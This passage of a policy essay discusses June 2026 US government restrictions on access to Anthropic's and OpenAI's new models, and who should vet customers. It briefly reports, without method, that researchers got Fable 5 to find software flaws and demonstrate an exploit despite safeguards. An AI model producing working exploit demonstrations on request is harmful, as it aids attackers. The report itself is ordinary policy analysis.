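In June 2026 the US government briefly took over much of the decision about who got access. On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily let the government examine powerful models for up to 30 days before release. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. On 12 June the government banned all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone. Before adopting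 an entry condition it can't check, a provider should consider that enforcing it may mean refusing everyone.

The government feared that hostile users could get around the safeguards, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, reviewed an analysis of the research and also found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, according to the Winnipeg Free Press's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

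On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners, whom officials approved one by one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). Both restrictions were short. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and OpenAI began releasing Sol to the public on 9 July after the government agreed (Quartz, 2026).

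There are good reasons to involve a government. It may know that an applicant is under investigation or is a front for a foreign intelligence service, which no SOC 2 report will reveal. It also has no fees at stake and can apply one standard to every provider.

But it isn't clear that the government used any of these advantages in June. Its test was nationality, which is very weak evidence of intent, and it excluded many honest defenders. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing companies one at a time with "No law. No process. No oversight", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI took part but said this kind of process shouldn't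 become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders.

The arrangements that followed were still hard for applicants to understand. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described the government's "trusted partner" list for early access to models as one of the most sought-after memberships in corporate America. In September a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had seen the framework but most open-source developers had not. Small applicants do badly under secret criteria because they can't tell what evidence to collect and have nobody in Washington to ask.

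Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process. For individual customers, a narrower government role might work better. The provider would decide, but would first ask the government whether there is a reason to refuse. The government may know something the provider doesn't, just as it knew about Martino before DigitalMint did. But investigators often can't reveal an open case, and an honest firm refused on secret information couldn't correct a mistake. It would need a right of appeal to someone allowed to see the file.
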